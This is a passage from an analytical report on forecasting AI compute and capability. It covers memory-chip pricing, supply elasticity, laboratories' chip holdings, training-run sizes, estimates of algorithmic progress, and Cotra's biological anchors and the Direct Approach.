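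Memory makers took much more of the new money. Micron's gross margin went from 44.7% to 86.8% in a year, according to Mynavi News' *Micronの超絶決算が継続中* (2026), so its prices went from 1.8 to 7.6 times its costs. Quarterly revenue rose from $11.3 billion to $54.2 billion. Applying the margins to those revenues shows that the cost of the goods sold rose only from about $6.3 billion to $7.2 billion. About $42 billion of the $43 billion increase in revenue was therefore gross profit. Micron's customers paid almost five times as much for products that cost 14% more to make. (They probably received more than 14% more memory, since production costs per bit tend to fall.)

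SK hynix (2026) reported an operating margin of 80% for the third quarter, compared with 47% a year earlier according to Infobae's *SK Hynix logra ventas récord y triplica el beneficio* (2026). Operating margin also subtracts research and administration, so it runs lower than gross margin. SK hynix's revenue grew 32% over the previous quarter, and Hardwareluxx's *SK hynix weiter mit historischen Umsatz- und Gewinnrekorden* (2026) puts the rise in its DRAM prices in the high 20s of percent, so most of that growth was price. (DRAM is the main working memory in computers, and HBM is one form of it.)

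These margins cover whole companies, and margins on HBM alone have probably been lower. 박 (2026) reports in *마이크론, 4분기 매출 73조…1년 새 4.8배 '사상 최대'* that Micron expects sharp HBM price increases to narrow the profitability gap between HBM and ordinary DRAM. The price of memory for AI chips may therefore still rise.

Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of AI chip component costs grew from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. The range for the later figure is 54–73% if every component's cost is off in the least favourable direction. These costs exclude the rest of the server, networking and buildings. The four big US designers spent about $52 billion on components in 2025, while buyers of AI chips spent about $196 billion, according to Epoch AI's price-performance data. Memory cost the designers $32 billion, or about a sixth of what buyers paid.

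When a component gets more expensive, the effect on a chip's price depends on what the designer does with its profit margin. Suppose a chip sells for $100 and costs $25 to make, including $15.75 for memory, and memory prices double.

| Designer's response | Chip price | Designer's gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| Absorbs the extra cost | $100 | 59% |
| Passes on the extra cost only | $116 | 65% |
| Keeps its percentage margin | $163 | 75% |

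Nvidia has so far partly absorbed the increase in memory prices. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Says Memory Pricing Beyond 'Expectations'* (2026) reports that Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, expected memory prices to reduce the company's gross margin to 71–72% around the end of the year. She expected a margin of 72–73% in fiscal 2028, which begins in February 2027, as price increases Nvidia had already made took effect. NDTV Profit's *'Momentum Is Real'* reported the same outlook in November.

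Nvidia's margin is falling because its costs are rising, so the lower margin doesn't imply lower prices. If prices stay the same, a fall in margin from 75% to 71.5% means that costs have risen 14%. Putting the lower margin into the price formula with costs unchanged would instead give a 12% price cut. A forecaster therefore needs an estimate of cost as well as margin.

Higher component prices also inflate capex. Microsoft's $190 billion capex outlook included about $25 billion to cover these higher prices, according to Epoch AI's *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs*, and Meta cited them when it raised its capex range by $10 billion. Dividing Microsoft's full $190 billion by the previous prices would overestimate what it could buy by 15%. Some of the increases in capex guidance during 2026 therefore covered higher prices and added no computing power.

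### Google's and Amazon's own chips

The largest buyers can avoid paying Nvidia's margin by designing their own chips. This helps explain why Google's TPU v6e scores 5.88 in Epoch AI's price-performance data, while Nvidia's GB300 scores 2.33.

Google's advantage on this measure seems to come from paying less profit to suppliers rather than from a chip that is cheaper to make for the same computing power. If the GB300 carries Nvidia's overall margin of 75%, selling it at cost would multiply its score by four, to 9.3. Even if its peak speed is overstated by half because of the 4-bit rating, that score would be about 6, level with the TPU's. The comparison is rough because Google's price still includes its partner's margin, and the GB300's margin may be higher or lower than Nvidia's average.

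If an average buyer could switch from GB300s to TPUs at Google's cost, chip price-performance would rise 2.5x. With chips making up half the cost of a data centre, the data centre's overall price-performance would rise 1.43x, which is about a year of normal progress. Most buyers can't get that price, although Google and its partner Broadcom have begun selling TPUs to other companies.

Nvidia's margin was higher in mid-2026 than a year earlier, even as TPU shipments grew. Competition normally forces sellers to cut prices, but a seller whose output is already committed to buyers doesn't need to. Amazon, which has its own Trainium chips, agreed in August to deploy another 2 million Nvidia chips, according to CIO Dive.

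Custom chips also use the same scarce parts. Epoch AI found that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon consumed nearly all the world's HBM in the second half of 2025, so when Google gets more memory for its TPUs, some other designer gets less. Google gets more computing power per dollar, but the world's total hardly changes unless TPUs do more arithmetic per gigabyte of memory. The saving on margin therefore belongs in a forecast for Google but not in a production-based forecast for the world.

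### When supply is fixed

The elasticity of supply is the percentage by which sellers increase their output when the price rises 1%. If the elasticity is ε, quantity is proportional to price^ε. Spending is price times quantity, so it is proportional to price^(1+ε), and

**quantity ∝ spending^(ε/(1+ε))**

With an elasticity of zero, extra spending buys nothing extra and only raises the price. The table shows what happens when spending doubles.

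| Elasticity of supply | Quantity bought | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00x | 2.00x |
| 0.5 | 1.26x | 1.59x |
| 1 | 1.41x | 1.41x |
| 4 | 1.74x | 1.15x |
| Very large | 2.00x | 1.00x |

The supply of memory has been close to the top of the table. SemiAnalysis estimated that contract prices for DDR5, a common type of DRAM, were about five times as high in early 2026 as a year earlier. Micron expects the industry's DRAM shipments to grow by a percentage in the low 20s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory* (2026). If shipments grew at about that yearly rate while prices quintupled, the elasticity of supply is about 0.12, and doubling spending on memory buys only about 8% more of it. Supply probably responds even less to price than this, because manufacturers would have increased output somewhat anyway.

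Supply to AI companies can be more elastic than total supply because they can outbid other buyers. They already do this for logic wafers, and may be doing something similar for memory. In the latest quarter, Micron's consumer division was the only one of its divisions to ship less memory. A production-based forecast that used the growth of the whole memory industry would miss such a shift.

Supply becomes more elastic as manufacturers build factories, but the lead times are long. SK hynix expects the memory shortage to last through 2030. Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026) reports that the company regards its output as effectively sold out for the next three years. Mediafax's *Cererea pentru cipurile AI este de două ori mai mare decât oferta* (2026) reports that SK hynix puts demand for its HBM at twice what it can deliver. A seller negotiating five-year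 contracts has reasons to stress scarcity, and customers who fear a shortage may ask for more than they need. But buyers are also committing money. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in six months, and that the latest increase was mostly for memory over several years.

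High prices can also make the shortage worse for a while. SemiAnalysis describes cloud companies that bought hardware early because they expected prices to rise, which tightened supply. Server makers raised prices by more than their component costs had risen, and some operators delayed or abandoned data centres that no longer looked profitable, which kept computing power off the rental market and pushed rents up. SemiAnalysis helps customers find chips to rent, so it sees these deals at first hand but also has a commercial interest in the market.

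It is therefore a mistake to forecast spending and price-performance separately and then multiply them. Suppose spending will grow either 1.5x or 2.5x next year, and price-performance either 1.2x or 1.6x. If the two are independent, compute could grow anywhere from 1.8x to 4x. If supply is nearly fixed, high spending goes with high prices, and the plausible combinations are 2.5 × 1.2 = 3x and 1.5 × 1.6 = 2.4x. A simulation that draws the two independently will therefore give a range that is too wide at both ends. Over ten years the relationship may reverse if Wright's law holds, with higher spending going with faster growth in price-performance.

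For the next year or two, a forecaster can estimate the amount of new compute from chip production, then use spending to work out its price. Nvidia expects revenue to grow about 75% in fiscal 2028. If price-performance grows 1.4x, Nvidia's customers will get 2.45x as much new computing power as the year before. If more expensive memory limits that growth to 1.2x, they will get 2.1x. Forecasters can use memory and packaging output to judge which is more likely before the chips ship.

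A fall in spending would have the opposite effect, as Nesov's commenter expected. Take the $100 chip with $15.75 of memory in it, and suppose that a glut cuts memory prices by three quarters and Nvidia's margin drops to 50%. The chip would then sell for about $26. If chips had been half the cost of a data centre, the data centre would become 1.58x cheaper, equivalent to 16 months of progress at 1.4x a year. Computing power could keep growing quickly for a year or two on a flat budget, and a forecaster might wrongly conclude that hardware progress had sped up.

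## How much compute goes into training one model

No developer trains a model on all the world's AI chips. To get from the world total to a single run, a forecaster estimates

**training compute = the world's AI computing power × the laboratory's share of it × the share of the laboratory's chips in the run × utilisation × length of the run**

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve. The world total is the best known of these numbers, because chip makers report their sales. Laboratories publish little about the rest.

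### What the laboratories have

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers were using for all purposes at the end of 2025.

| Laboratory | H100-equivalents in use | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
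| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Together, the five laboratories had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Chip makers had sold roughly 20 million by then, but new chips take time to install. Epoch AI estimates that 16 million were running if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six. The five laboratories therefore had between 38% and 51% of the running total, and OpenAI alone had 11–15%.

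OpenAI's figure is fairly solid because the company disclosed the power capacity of its data centres, 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts that capacity to chips by assuming that OpenAI added the same mix of chips that Nvidia was selling at the time. A separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud bill gives 1.64 million. Anthropic's figure is weaker because it relies on a memo that OpenAI wrote about Anthropic for OpenAI's own investors. For Google and Meta, the difficulty is estimating what share of each company's chips goes to its AI laboratory. A forecaster who credits DeepMind with all of the roughly 5 million H100-equivalents that Google owned would probably overstate DeepMind's compute threefold.

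### Experiments, users and the final run

The best-documented budget is OpenAI's for 2024. Epoch AI reconstructed it from press reports about documents that OpenAI had shown to investors. OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute, $1.8 billion on inference and an uncertain amount on research compute, which the accounts spread over several years. If they spread it over two, research took $2 billion, and the total was about $7 billion. (The documents date from September 2024, so the last quarter is a projection.)

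The largest run of that period produced GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimates that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Taking the geometric mean of each range gives 63,000 chips, 122 days and $2.12 per chip-hour, for a total of about $390 million. That is less than 6% of OpenAI's compute spending for the year. Even if every number were at the top of its range, the run would have cost $1.2 billion, about a sixth of that spending.

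The final runs behind the models OpenAI released in this period cost about $500 million, a tenth of its research and development (R&D) compute spending. The rest went to experiments, training data generation, and models that were never released. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, checked this pattern against the stock-market filings of two much smaller Chinese developers. Final runs accounted for 12% of R&D compute spending at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on a rough estimate for one model family, Hailuo, and falls to about 12% if Hailuo is excluded. Dividing a laboratory's R&D compute budget by the price of computing would therefore overestimate the compute used in its final runs by a factor of four to ten. The factor is probably somewhat lower when measured in FLOP, because experiments leave chips idle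 more often than final runs do.

A training run's share of a company's chips is larger than its share of the year's compute, because the run lasts only part of the year. OpenAI had about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and 386,000 a year later, so it probably had around 200,000 in the middle of 2024. GPT-4.5 would then have used nearly a third of them for a third of the year, or about a tenth of the year's compute. The run's share of spending is lower, perhaps because the spending covered more than chip time or because OpenAI had more chips than estimated here. Dean forecasts a run that uses 40% of the leading company's chips for eight months, or 27% of the year's compute. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's 2025 budget, which it split about evenly between R&D and inference. A run of that size would have used more than half of the R&D compute, whereas final training runs used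 about a tenth of it in 2024.

Serving users also takes chips that could be used for training. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* considers a 10²⁷ FLOP training run at a time when OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs. The run would probably have tied up half of them for three months, which Josh You of Epoch AI thought would be "pretty irresponsible" for a company that needed the chips for customers and experiments.

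### Run length and utilisation

Epoch AI has divided the growth in training compute since 2018 into faster chips (1.41x a year), more chips (1.69x) and longer runs (1.53x). Longer runs supplied about a third of the growth in logarithmic terms, but runs can't keep getting longer for long.

The limit comes from the cost of starting early. A developer that wants the best possible model by a fixed date can train for longer, or wait and start with better chips and algorithms. Suppose it starts L years before the deadline, can't upgrade during the run, and faces hardware and algorithms that improve at a combined logarithmic rate g. The effective compute of the run is then proportional to

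**L × e^(−gL)**

which is largest when L = 1/g. If algorithms improve 3x a year and hardware 1.35x, g is ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40, so the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. This matches the median in Epoch AI's analysis, which has a range of 6 to 14 months. Faster progress makes the best run shorter. With algorithms improving 6x a year, it would last less than six months.

The length of frontier training runs has grown about 1.4x a year since 2020. At that rate, runs would reach the limit around May 2027, with a range of August 2025 to September 2029. Growth in training compute would then slow from 5x a year to 3.6x if nothing else changed. A developer could compensate by using more chips. It might also exceed the limit if it can add new chips partway through a run, which Epoch AI considers feasible.

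Utilisation has contributed little to the growth in training compute. It rose about 1.1x a year among the 22 models with estimates, and it cannot exceed 100%. It still affects how much compute a single model is estimated to have used. The middle estimates for GPT-4.5 give 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 30% utilisation and 2.6 × 10²⁶ at 40%.

Utilisation also depends on the kind of training. Denain and Wu assume 15–35% for ordinary training on the H800, a version of the H100 made for China. They assume much less for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success, because the chips spend most of their time generating the attempts. Their range is 5–20% in the article's main text and 1–10% in its appendix. At the geometric midpoints of these ranges, an hour of reinforcement learning performs between a seventh and just under half as many FLOP as an hour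 of ordinary training. As developers do more reinforcement learning, a forecast that holds utilisation at 30% will overestimate the FLOP performed by the same chips.

### A trend with little recent data

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of the largest language models at each date has grown 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. The growth rate depends on which models are included. In a 2024 analysis of the ten largest AI models of any kind, Epoch AI found growth of 4.2x a year since 2018. Including two outliers, the Go-playing systems AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, lowered this to 3.3x, because they used so much compute for their time that later growth looked slower.

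The same analysis allows a small test of the method. From data up to June 2020, a forecaster would have estimated growth of 3.2x a year for notable models or 6.9x for the largest ones. Starting from GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ FLOP in May 2020, these rates put the largest run at between 8 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP by March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is within that range, though the range had grown to a factor of nine in less than three years.

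A similar test for 2026 would be harder because developers disclose less. Even for 2023, Epoch AI could estimate training compute for only 44 of 70 notable new models, and in May 2026 it described its data on closed frontier models after early 2025 as limited. The growth rate of "5x a year since 2020" therefore mostly describes 2020 to early 2025. The largest training run in Epoch AI's summary of its findings is xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At 5x a year, the record would have passed 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by November 2026, but chip counts alone can't show whether it did.

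### Training compute can't outgrow the chips

Training compute has been growing 5x a year and the computing power of chips sold 2.5x. If both rates continued, the largest run's share of each year's new computing power would double annually. From a starting share of 1%, it would reach 100% in

**ln(100) / ln(5 / 2.5) = 6.6 years**

and soon afterwards it would need more chips than exist. The gap has to close before then, either because training compute slows or because chip production speeds up.

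This calculation compares a run with one year's chip sales, but developers also train on chips from earlier years. In 2025 buyers added about 14 million H100-equivalents, and the stock reached about 21 million. If sales keep growing 2.5x a year, a run that starts at 1% of annual sales overtakes the whole stock after 7.4 years, so using annual sales alone puts the crossover about nine months too early. Extending the stock's past growth of 3.3x a year would be a worse mistake, giving 11 years from a 1% start. The stock grew that fast because sales surged in 2023, and if sales grow 2.5x a year, its growth will fall toward the same rate within a few years.

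The true share was probably lower than the round figure of 1%. An average of about 10 million H100-equivalents were running during 2025. At 30% utilisation, they could perform roughly 10²⁹ FLOP in a year, and Grok 4's training would be 0.5% of that. Starting from 0.5% instead of 1% adds one more year.

A single laboratory would run out of chips much sooner than the world would. The table starts with a 1% share of the world's compute, doubles that share each year, and uses the laboratories' holdings at the end of 2025.

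| What the run would use up | Share of the world's compute | Years from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Half of OpenAI's compute | 5.5% | 2.5 |
| All of OpenAI's compute | 11% | 3.5 |
| All the compute of the five laboratories | 38% | 5.2 |
| All the world's compute | 100% | 6.6 |

OpenAI has to serve users and run experiments, so the first row is the most relevant. The laboratories can delay the date by taking a larger share of the world's chips, as OpenAI and Anthropic have been doing. Anyone who forecasts that training compute will keep growing 5x a year to 2030 should therefore say which laboratory will have the chips and what it will give up to use them.

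### Compute after pretraining

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to OpenAI having found a better use for the compute. Developers first pretrain a language model on a huge body of text and then post-train it to follow instructions and solve problems. Until recently, they typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Around September 2024, they learned to use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, which work through a problem in many steps before answering.

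Epoch AI illustrates the gain with a model that costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, a model that costs $20 million to pretrain and the same $2 million to post-train could perform as well. The tenfold saving in pretraining is a rough figure from limited data, and it varies between benchmarks. OpenAI could presumably have done better by applying the methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. But that would have required more experiments and training tasks, and OpenAI's competitors were already ahead in coding.

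The cost of developing GPT-5 probably didn't fall. OpenAI's R&D compute spending was due to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, and its total computing power grew 4.5x during 2025. A forecaster who tracked only the final run's compute would have seen a decline in a year when the company's resources grew rapidly. GPT-5 was only partly an exception. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, whereas growth of 5x a year would have meant 56 times as much. The models trained with the most compute, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, weren't clearly the best.

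Epoch AI expected the decline to be temporary. One estimate was that the compute used for reasoning training was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would grow from 1% of pretraining compute to equal it in eight months, and tripling it from there would double the total compute for the run. Developers would then need larger runs to keep improving, so Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. A good estimate of the training compute for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, would test this prediction.

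Reasoning models create a more lasting problem for the method because they also use more compute each time they run. The same trained model can do better on a hard problem if it gets more steps to work on it, so one figure for training compute can correspond to several levels of ability. It is also less clear what the figure should count. If a large model generates the training data for a small one, it is debatable whether the small model's total should include the compute that trained the large one.

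Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6x. The growth in computing power is the better guide to how large training runs can become, and the growth in agent capacity is the better guide to how many agents can work at once or how long each can spend on a task.

Demand may be growing even faster. Epoch AI warned in May 2026 that a shortage of compute was probably near, especially for agents working with long contexts, and would raise the price of access to the best models. Higher prices also increase the revenue a laboratory gives up when it moves chips from serving customers to a long training run. A forecast several years ahead is therefore safer if it starts from a laboratory's total compute rather than its largest run, and estimates pretraining, post-training and use separately.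 Training compute is still the better input for questions about the run itself, such as when a model will cross a legal threshold set in FLOP.

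## Converting compute into capability

To predict ability from training compute, a forecaster has to estimate how much algorithms will improve and what a given amount of effective compute can do. Estimates of algorithmic progress run from about 2x to almost 60x a year. Some of that spread is ordinary error, but much of it comes from researchers measuring different things under the same name.

### Estimating algorithmic efficiency

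A widely used figure for algorithmic progress, about 3x a year, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). The paper covers 103 transformers (the design behind today's language models) and 127 other models, mostly of older designs. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports the 2024 paper's main result, which is that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is an efficiency gain of 2.7x a year, with a range of 1.8x to 6.3x. The data stop in 2023 and cover only pretraining, so the figure is best treated as a historical estimate.

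Compute-equivalent gain measures the value of a single improvement as the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to match the older method. *Algorithmic progress in language models* puts the gain from the transformer at 7x. On a logarithmic scale, that is about a fifth of the algorithmic progress in the period the paper covers, or nearly two years' worth.

These numbers come from fitting a formula to models that differ in many ways. Newer models had both better algorithms and more compute, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) used controlled experiments, removing one improvement at a time from a small modern transformer and measuring how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than 2x. Together, the tested improvements reduced it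 by 7.9x relative to an LSTM, the leading design before the transformer, whereas multiplying their separate gains would have given 21.7x. A forecaster therefore can't multiply the published gains from individual improvements to get their combined effect.

Next, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes, and the transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed 7.9x less compute to reach a modest level of loss and 29x less to reach a better one. This happens when the two designs' losses fall at different rates. If the excess loss of the old design falls as C^(−a) and that of the new design as C^(−b), with b larger than a, then

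**compute-equivalent gain ∝ C^(1 − a/b)**

With a at 0.08 and b at 0.10, for illustration, the gain from switching grows 1.6x with every tenfold increase in compute.

Gundlach and colleagues extend their curves to a typical large model of 2023, trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, and attribute a 352x gain to the switch from LSTMs to early transformers. They attribute another 3.7x to a better balance between model size and training data, and 2.6x to everything else they count. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360x, or 2.1x a year. The first two grow with scale and account for 88% of the total in logarithmic terms. For a model trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the algorithmic progress of the decade might amount to 20x, less than the 32x that Moore's law would give over ten years.

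(The older study's total was 22,000x. Spread evenly over eleven years, that is 2.5x a year, so the two estimates are closer than 2.1x and 2.8x, the rates that Gundlach and colleagues compare.)

The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, so the 2023 figures are a long extrapolation, but the gap between transformers and LSTMs did widen within the range that Gundlach and colleagues tested. Researchers have also spent far more effort tuning transformers than LSTMs, and a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap.

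If gains depend on scale, the algorithmic term in the forecast also depends on the compute term. A forecaster who assumes that compute will stop growing while algorithms still improve 3x a year may be counting gains that only larger models would have delivered. The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers, all with a "mixture of experts", which uses only part of the network for each token. The series improves 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but shows no improvement against ordinary transformers because its advantage over them stays at 2x. A forecast of progress beyond today's models should therefore use today's models as the baseline.

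### Catching up and moving the frontier

Effective compute should reflect what better algorithms add at the frontier. Measuring this requires knowing how much compute developers would have needed to build today's best model with last year's methods. Nobody trains a model this way, so researchers have to infer the amount. They can much more easily measure catch-up, which is how much less compute a developer needs today to match last year's best model.

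The compute needed to match an existing level of AI capability has fallen very fast. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis averages ten benchmarks into its Intelligence Index. Among models released from 2023 to 2025 that reached a given score on this index with less compute than any earlier model, the compute needed fell 16x a year at the median score level, and 57x a year in an average that gives more weight to the better-documented levels. For example, Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and performed better with about a tenth of the training compute.

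These rates overstate progress at the frontier for several reasons. Developers can train a small model on the outputs of a stronger one (distillation), but the first model to reach a given level has no stronger model to learn from. The first model may also have been wasteful, so part of the fall in compute comes from correcting that waste. (Leaving out Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, two models with a reputation for inefficiency, lowers the weighted average from 57x to 44x but doesn't change the median.) Newer models also have more reasoning training, so they save compute in training by using more when they run. Developers may also have tuned newer models to the benchmarks. The rates at individual score levels run from 2x to 30,000x, so 16x to 57x is only a rough guide even to how soon smaller developers can reproduce an ability.

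Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to measure the frontier. They combined 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability score per model, and Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They then assumed that

**capability = k × ln(training compute) + b**

where b represents the quality of the algorithms. To estimate k, they used three families of Meta's Llama models. Models within a family share the same methods but differ in size, so their scores show what compute alone adds. The average k was 0.168. With the effect of compute removed, b rose 0.297 a year among frontier models. Getting the same improvement from compute alone would take e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6x, more compute every year.

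The uncertainty range for this estimate is 1x to 50x, mainly because k comes from only twelve models. The first two Llama families give estimates of 5x and 4x. In the third, Llama 3.1, the larger models gained less from their extra compute, which lowers k. More of the overall improvement then has to come from algorithms, and the estimate rises to 20x. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of that family but had no strong reason to exclude it. They also assume that algorithmic gains are the same at every scale, which Gundlach and colleagues' experiments contradict.

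Models have become cheaper to run, too. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2026) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5–10 a year between April 2024 and November 2025. To isolate the contribution of better algorithms, the study looked only at open-weight models, which sellers price close to cost, and removed the effect of cheaper hardware, which left a decline of about 3x a year. This rate is useful for estimating how many AI agents the world can run, but it doesn't belong in the formula for effective training compute.

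| Estimate | What stays constant | Period | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining performance | 2012–2023 | About 3x |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining loss, compared with an LSTM | 2012–2023 | 2.1x |
| Ho and colleagues | Combined benchmark score, for frontier models | Up to 2025 | 6x (1–50x) |
| Lowest-compute model at each score | Intelligence Index score | 2023–2025 | 16–57x |
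| *The Price of Progress* | Benchmark score, for the cost of running a model | 2024–2025 | About 3x |

Rates of 3x and 6x a year are both defensible for the frontier, and a forecaster should run the calculation with each. Using a catch-up rate of 16x a year when the frontier rate is actually 3x would overestimate effective compute by a factor of more than 4,000 after five years.

### A requirement from biology

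Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast converts compute into capability with a single threshold. The threshold is the compute needed, with 2020 algorithms, to train a model that could change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible, and used the computation that produced the brain as a guide to how much a machine's training would need. Because the brain's "training" can be defined in several ways, she used six estimates, called anchors, and gave each a weight.

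| Anchor | What it is based on | Median training compute | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from childhood to age 32 | 10²⁸ FLOP | 5% |
| Neural network (three versions) | Training a network that computes as fast as a brain | Depends on the version | 15%, 30% and 20% |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ FLOP | 10% |
| Evolution | All the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ FLOP | 10% |

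The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six anchors are far too low.

The evolution anchor multiplies the brainpower of an average ancestor by the number of animals alive and the time since neurons appeared. Cotra assumed about 10²¹ animals at any moment, each with as much computing power as a nematode worm. The neural network anchors, which carry 65% of the weight, start from the FLOP a brain performs per second and estimate the parameters of a network that runs at that speed. Scaling laws then suggest how many training examples such a network needs, and the total is

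**training compute = FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds per example × number of examples**

A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. The middle term, the horizon length, is how much experience the model needs before its performance can be judged. This might be one second for predicting the next word and years for running a company. The three versions of the anchor assume short, medium and long horizons. Cotra considered values from one second to a billion seconds and called the horizon length the largest source of uncertainty in her estimate.

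Combined with her projections of prices, spending and algorithms, the anchors gave an 8% chance that the compute would be affordable by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The section on past forecasts scores the inputs behind those dates. One advantage of the anchors is that they don't depend on any trend in AI performance. But the lifetime and evolution anchors differ by 13 orders of magnitude even though they describe the same brain, so the result depends heavily on how the anchors are weighted, which is a matter of judgement.

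Recent models are a weak test of the lowest anchor, the lifetime anchor. Training Grok 4 in 2025 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If algorithms had improved 3x a year since 2020, matching it with 2020 algorithms would have taken about 10²⁹ FLOP, ten times that anchor's median. Grok 4 didn't transform the world, which is evidence against the lifetime anchor but almost no evidence about the others.

### A bound from scaling laws

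Epoch AI's 2023 model uses an argument called the Direct Approach, which is based on imitation rather than biology. If a language model could write scientific papers that expert readers couldn't tell from human ones, it could presumably do the scientific work behind them. Scaling laws predict how closely a language model of a given size imitates human text, so they also suggest how much compute a model would need to write such papers.

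The calculation starts from a scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022, known as the Chinchilla law:

L = E + A·N^(−0.34) + B·D^(−0.28)

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, A and B are constants, and E is the lowest possible loss. A model's loss above E measures how far its predictions differ from human text. This excess is also roughly the evidence an ideal judge gains from each token about whether a person or a machine wrote the text, so the judge needs to read more text when the excess is smaller.

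Epoch AI used a central value of about 21,000 tokens for the length of text that should fool a human expert, which is a few times the length of a typical paper. It assumed that a human judge needs about 53 times as much text as an ideal judge, so the ideal judge must still be unsure after about 400 tokens. If "sure" means odds of nine to one, the excess loss must be below ln(9)/400, or about 0.0055. Under the scaling law, the combination of parameters and data that reaches this level with the least compute requires about 10³⁴ FLOP. This rough calculation uses only the central values, whereas Epoch AI draws each input from a distribution.

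The compute estimate is extremely sensitive to the length of text that has to fool the judge. Halving the allowed excess loss multiplies the compute by 2^(1/0.34 + 1/0.28), or about 90. Epoch AI's 80% interval for the length is 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, which by itself covers 13 orders of magnitude of compute, as wide as the gap between Cotra's lifetime and evolution anchors. Both the interval and the factor of 53 came from a poll of Epoch AI's own staff.

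Epoch AI regards the result as a soft upper bound, because there may be ways to automate reasoning that take less compute than imitating human text almost perfectly. To get a central estimate, it moved the whole distribution toward 10²⁵ FLOP, about the size of the largest training run at the time, by multiplying each value's distance from that point, in orders of magnitude, by five sevenths. This lowers 10³⁴ FLOP to about 3 × 10³¹. Epoch AI also adjusted for the fact that no existing model was transformative yet.

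With these choices, the model gave a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and 85% by 2050, with a median of 2029. Epoch AI said these were not its researchers' overall views. The five-sevenths adjustment alone cuts the requirement by a factor of several hundred, and the reasons for adjusting downward don't determine by how much. The scaling law also comes from internet text and may not describe scientific writing.

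Cotra's method and the Direct Approach estimate when compute will cross a threshold but don't predict what models will be able to do before then, so it takes a long time to find out whether the threshold was right.

### A fitted relation to measured performance

A forecaster can instead fit a curve to the abilities of existing models and check its predictions every year. Ho and colleagues' capability score can serve this purpose because it also predicts METR's time horizon fairly well, with an R² of 0.85 (1 is a perfect fit). Each additional point of capability multiplies the horizon by about 40 (e^3.69). Capability rises by 0.168 for each unit of ln(compute), so the elasticity of the time horizon with respect to compute is 3.69 × 0.168, or 0.62. Ten times the compute therefore gives a horizon about four times as long. The three Llama families separately give elasticities between 0.44 and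 0.74.

Whitfill and colleagues estimated the same elasticity more directly and got 0.454, so that ten times the compute gives a horizon 2.8 times as long. Their model, introduced earlier, has the time horizon Y depend on effective compute, Y = F(A × C), where A is algorithms and C is training compute. What it adds to a simple fit is an account of where A comes from. It borrows a standard equation from the economics of research:

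**growth rate of A = constant × E^λ / A^β**

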